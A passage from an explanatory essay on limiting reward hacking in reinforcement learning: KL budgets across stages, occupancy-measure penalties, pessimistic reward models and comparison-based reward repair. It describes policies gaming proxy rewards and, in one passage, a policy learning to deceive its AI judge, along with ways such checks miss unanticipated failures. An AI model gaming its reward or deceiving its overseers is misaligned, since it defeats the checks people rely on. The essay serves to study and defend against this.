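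| Stages | Highest probability if each stage keeps the top tenth | Highest probability with a budget of 1 nat per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in 100 billion | 4.3% |
| 2 | one in 10 billion | 53% |
| 3 | one in a billion | 100% |
| 6 | one in a million | 100% |

The last column assumes that the proxy reward favours the event strongly enough for training to use the whole budget on it. Making this event certain in a single stage would require 27.6 nats. Three stages of 1 nat are enough because each stage measures divergence from a reference under which the event has already become more common.

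Checking each new reference stops the limits from compounding across stages. If developers establish that a new reference causes the accident at most once in a million outputs, a stage that keeps the top tenth can raise the rate to at most one in 100,000, however many stages came before. To establish the one-in-a-million limit by random sampling with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about three million outputs without an accident. They would have to repeat this for every new reference, and the sampling helps only if they can recognise the accident.

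### Who can check the new reference

In Nvidia's recipe, a program could do most of the checking, because the validation set came from benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles, where answers can be scored automatically. Such scores can detect a loss of skill, but they resemble the training rewards, so a policy that passes a weak test without solving the task could raise both its reward and its validation score.

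When people can't judge a policy's outputs, developers could use the previous reference to review them. They would then have to trust each policy's judgement as well as its behaviour, and a policy can learn to deceive its judge, as one did in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Because the reviewer and its successor come from the same chain of training, they might also miss the same errors.

Developers can still check some things without knowing the right answer, such as whether a policy changed protected files. But these checks cover only the types of accident that designers have anticipated. For any other type, approving a new reference adds no protection, and the limit on the accident's probability keeps rising tenfold per stage. After several stages, the remaining accidents are likely to be the ones the checks miss.

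Updating the reference could therefore take a system far from human behaviour, but its safety would depend on the checks. Audits like those Moya and colleagues propose could serve as these checks where auditors can tell correct answers from reward hacks.

### Constraining states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the reference policy fixed, but their penalty compares occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

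In long tasks, two policies with similar action probabilities can have very different occupancy measures. Suppose an agent makes 300 decisions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance under the base policy of leading to a bad state that the agent can't leave. A new policy raises this chance to 1 per cent. Averaged over the 300 decisions, the divergence between the policies' actions is less than 0.005 nats. But the share of time spent in the bad state, with all steps weighted equally, rises from 14 to 68 per cent. This difference alone produces a divergence of about 0.79 nats between the occupancy measures. The change would also show up in the total divergence between actions, which is about 1.3 nats.

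Something similar happened in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar to it when their actions were compared, but over time it took patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

The earlier guarantee for correlated proxies applies to occupancy measures. If ρ is the correlation, g the gain in proxy reward and χ² the divergence between the two occupancy measures, the gain in true reward is at least

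(1/ρ) · [ g − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Training to increase this lower bound can't cause reward hacking as long as the bound stays above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty based on average differences between actions can give this guarantee in general, because for any such penalty there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

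They tested the idea on the three control tasks described earlier and on RLHF. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, using its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
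| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The largest difference was in the glucose task, where penalties on actions gave no improvement over the base policy. The χ² penalty on occupancy achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. It achieved 84 per cent in the traffic task but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task, possibly because the best pandemic policies lead to states the base policy rarely visits. Choosing the best weight for each method required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

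In RLHF the penalties coincide, because a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt doesn't affect any later state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. The states would then include things such as the contents of a computer's files, and developers would have to estimate the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it in their experiments by training a discriminator network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, but errors in such a network would make the penalty inaccurate.

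This proposal denies premise 4. If hacks lead to unusual states and useful behaviour doesn't, a constraint can exclude the hacks and permit the useful behaviour. This assumes that the base policy already visits the states the system needs. A system that treated patients more consistently might pass through familiar states, but one that developed a new medicine would probably have to create unfamiliar ones. If an improvement requires a state or action that the base policy never reaches, the lower bound can't show it. Even when the base policy reaches everything required, the bound can fail. For every level of correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a better policy exists but the bound can't rise above zero.

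### What a distance limit leaves uncorrected

A KL limit can reduce the damage from a faulty reward, but it doesn't repair the reward. Suppose the true reward and the proxy's error each vary within a fixed range. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average of either by at most its range times √(K/2).

Cutting the KL budget to a quarter therefore halves the maximum that errors can add to the proxy reward, but it also halves the maximum gain in true reward. Halving the range of the error reduces what errors can add by the same amount without lowering the maximum gain in true reward. This is the main reason to correct the reward, if designers can do so without checking every output.

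### Pessimistic reward models

One way is to make the reward model give low scores where it lacks evidence. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then fine-tune it in repeated rounds. In each round, a best-of-n search finds the answers that the current model scores highest. Fine-tuning then minimises

average score of the best-of-n answers − average score of a reference policy's answers + w · (error on the human comparisons)

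The first part lowers the scores of answers that a search would exploit, and the last part prevents the model from lowering scores that the human comparisons support. The weight w balances the two. The reference policy is only a baseline, needed because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

Liu, Lu and colleagues' adversary uses the same principle but keeps a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues argue that this penalty makes training too cautious when the reward model is already pessimistic. They trained a policy on the Reddit summarisation task using PPO without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the dataset's distribution but still performed about as well as or better than DPO, the χ² version of DPO and one other method. For best-of-n, pessimistic fine-tuning raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent.

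This is good evidence that a high KL divergence doesn't by itself mean a policy is hacking its reward. It also challenges premise 1, because a pessimistic reward model should leave fewer errors that raise the score.

However, the theoretical guarantee applies only to best-of-n selection, and it compares the result only with policies that the dataset covers. It also needs standard assumptions about how people's preferences reflect the true reward. In the three-answer example, suppose people have compared the ordinary answer with the good one but have never seen the hack. A pessimistic model can then lower the hack's score without contradicting any comparison. If people had never seen the good answer, the model could lower that score too. The method still penalises novelty, but it measures novelty by distance from the comparison data instead of the reference policy.

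The fine-tuning only lowers the scores of answers that appear among n samples, so it would almost always miss a hack that appears once in a million samples. A policy trained for long enough might still find that hack. If people mistakenly prefer the hack, their comparisons support its high score.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct a reward that a person has written by hand. Their method adds a learned correction to it and repeats these steps:

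1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of runs, one by this policy and one by a reference policy.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Update the correction to fit their answers.

In the traffic example, the first policy would block the on-ramps to raise the average speed. People would prefer the reference policy's ordinary driving, and the correction would lower the reward for blocking. The next policy might exploit a different error, which the next round of comparisons could reveal.

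Two extra terms limit how much the correction changes. The first keeps the correction close to zero for runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The second applies when the original reward ranked a pair of runs wrongly, and favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better one's. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. Both terms weaken over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

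The reference policy serves as a contrast, so it doesn't need to perform well. In the three-answer example, people would only have to notice that the hack is worse than the ordinary answer. The correction would push the hack's score below the ordinary answer's score of 0 and leave the good answer's score at 1. Training could then find the good answer even though nobody had demonstrated it or compared it with anything.

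Reward repair mostly keeps the original reward until a comparison contradicts it, so a useful new behaviour can keep its high score, but so can a hack that people haven't noticed. Pessimism instead gives neither a high score until the data support it. If an undetected hack could be catastrophic, repair is risky because the policy must display the hack before anyone can correct it. Running the early rounds in a simulation would reduce this risk where a realistic simulation exists.

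Repair consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives on benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good policies than methods that learned a reward from scratch. Like pessimistic reward models, it is a way to reject premise 1. It assumes that people can tell when the trained policy has done worse than the reference. The experiments didn't test this assumption with people, because a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random noise. If people consistently mistook a hack for good work, their preferences wouldn't lead the correction to lower the hack's score.
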